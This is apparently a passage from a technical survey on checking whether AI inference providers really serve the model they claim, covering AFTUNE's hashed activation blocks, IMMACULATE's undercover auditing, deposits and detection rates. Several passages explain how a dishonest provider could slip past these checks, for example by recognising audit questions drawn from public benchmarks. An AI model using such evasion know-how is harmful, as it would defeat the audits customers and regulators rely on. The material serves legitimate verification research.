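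Zhang and Wang conclude that the only equilibrium is for everyone to be honest, but they assume that two non-colluding servers never give matching answers unless both are honest. This assumption is reasonable for invented answers but less convincing for shortcuts, because two servers might independently choose the same compressed version of a popular model and, with the same sampling seed, produce the same text. If most servers did this, an honest server would be the one whose answer didn't match.

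The protocol also compares hashes, so honest servers' results must match to the last bit. To achieve this, Zhang and Wang propose fixed-point arithmetic and software floating-point arithmetic, neither of which is the fast arithmetic GPUs ordinarily use.

TAO pays the committee for random audits from users' fees, so members are paid even if no one finds cheating. But under its payment formulas, a committee member receives a fee after clearing the provider and a share of the penalty after convicting it. Unless the two payments are equal, members earn more from one verdict than from the other.

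### Cheats who do not care about the deposit

These calculations assume, as TrueBit does, that cheaters want money. Nodehi and colleagues' coding theory for networks with a dishonest majority similarly assumes that attackers want the system to accept their results, because accepted results earn rewards.

A deposit may not deter attackers who have other aims. An intruder who has taken over a provider's servers loses nothing when the provider forfeits its deposit. A saboteur who wants to alter one important reply may accept the penalty, or may be gone by the time anyone notices. A state that has agreed to limit its AI development might gain more from breaking the agreement than any deposit could offset.

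Cankaya treats such a state as a covert adversary, one that complies only when detection is likely. A 5% chance of detection would deter a company facing a large enough fine but may not deter a state, so the verifier has to raise that chance. Checking 32,000 requests instead of 3,200 would give the verifier a 96% chance of catching a state that misreports 0.01% of its computation. If a single altered reply could do serious damage, the verifier has to check every reply of that kind.

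### Who can check a model with secret weights

When a model's weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can recompute its replies without the provider's cooperation. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a test that compares the text from a service with the output of a genuine local copy. The test's queries don't follow a recognisable pattern, so a dishonest provider has difficulty singling them out for better treatment.

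A company that keeps its weights secret can give an outside auditor access to them. The auditor can then use fingerprints, token checks or exact recomputation, but every additional place that stores the weights is another target for thieves. The company can also check itself by having an isolated server repeat a sample of the replies, as in the defence against weight theft. This can expose an intruder, a faulty server or a dishonest cloud company that runs the model for the owner. It does little for customers, who must trust the company to report the result truthfully.

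The remaining option is to recompute inside a trusted execution environment on the provider's machines. The hardware certifies which program it ran, so outsiders learn whether the check passed without seeing the weights.

### AFTUNE's recorded blocks

Jin and colleagues built AFTUNE this way, for customers who fine-tune and use a model that stays on a cloud provider's machines. The provider publishes a hash of the base model before signing any contract, so it cannot prepare a tampered version for a particular customer.

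While the job runs, the provider sends the customer a hash of the activations at each boundary between blocks of layers. The GPU cuts each table of activations into pieces and hashes them in parallel, because hashing them one by one would slow the service. When the customer picks a block, the trusted environment checks the block's weights and recorded activations against the hashes before recomputing it. Each block's output is the next block's input, so the checks form a chain from the prompt to the reply.

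This design can check models too large to fit in the protected memory, which was 16 GB in the tests. Recording slowed Llama 3.1 8B by 4% to 14% and Qwen3-14B by 7% to 15%. Each request took 0.8 to 3.8 MB of storage, and verification took 6 to 27 seconds. Larger blocks reduced the slowdown and the storage but took longer to check. The default format was bf16. Jin and colleagues recommend FP32, which takes twice as much storage per activation.

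Their detection rates are for fine-tuning, where blocks also span several training steps. They calculated the rates below from the sampling formula for Llama 3.1 8B and 2,048 training examples, with four layers and eight steps per block. In the last three rows, the provider cheats in only one step.

| What the provider does | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the training steps | 5% | 99.3% |
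| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Replaces all layers | 20% | 87.3% |
| Changes a fifth of the weights | 30% | 51.4% |
| Changes a tenth of the weights | 50% | 50.0% |

The calculation is simpler for an ordinary reply, because generating a reply involves no training steps. If the reply came from another model, every block should fail, so checking one is enough. If the provider altered only one block, the customer detects the change only by checking that block.

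### IMMACULATE's undercover auditor

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) has the auditor pose as an ordinary customer. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model. With every reply, it also returns a commitment to the logits behind each token it sampled and each expert it used in a mixture-of-experts model. Storing only the top-ranked candidates keeps this record to about 1 KB per token. The auditor reveals itself and demands a proof only after it has received the reply and its commitment.

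To produce the proof, the provider reruns the request with the full-precision model and makes it follow the same choices. At each choice, the program measures the total variation distance between the recorded and recomputed probabilities. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The proof also shows that the recorded logits and the random seed lead to the published tokens, and that the number of tokens matches the bill. The billing check matters when a provider hides a model's reasoning from customers but charges for it.

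Honest and dishonest runs differ mostly in how often the distance is large. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of choices in bf16, 1.7% in FP8 and 11% when the 8-billion-parameter version answered instead. The auditor flags a reply if the share of large distances exceeds a threshold. For single replies, this caught 42% to 99% of model substitutions but only 1.3% to 10.3% of FP8 replies, depending on the model and the type of question.

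Guo and colleagues make up for the low rates with about 3,000 audits a day. Suppose a provider compresses a tenth of its requests and an audit detects 1% of these. Each audit has a 0.1% chance of flagging the provider, so the provider gets three flags a day on average. To protect honest providers, the auditor rejects a provider only after four flags in one day. This provider would reach four flags on about 35% of days and almost certainly within a month. A provider that compressed only 1% of its requests would reach four about once in 4,000 days, so the auditor would have to add up flags over many months to catch it.

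The protection for honest providers depends on an estimated false rejection rate. Guo and colleagues put it below one in 100,000 by fitting a statistical model to the most extreme honest results. They observed no false rejections in thousands of requests, which alone shows only that the rate is below about 0.1%. At that rate, an honest provider would also be flagged three times a day.

Recording the choices reduced the number of tokens served by 0.3% to 1%. Proofs took 400 to 900 times as long as the original replies, so 3,000 proofs take as long as 1.2 to 2.7 million replies. For a service with a billion requests a day, that would add 0.12% to 0.27% to the time spent on replies, but a service with a million would spend more time on proofs than on replies.

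The abstract describes IMMACULATE as working without trusted hardware, but the prototype computes its proofs inside TDX, Intel's trusted execution environment. The overhead was therefore measured on trusted hardware, and a cryptographic proof of the same calculation would probably take much longer.

The method is designed to catch providers who cheat on at least 10% of requests to save money. It does not cover attacks that make serving more expensive. The provider must also be unable to recognise the auditor. The tests used questions from public collections such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a provider could easily identify these questions and answer them with the full model.
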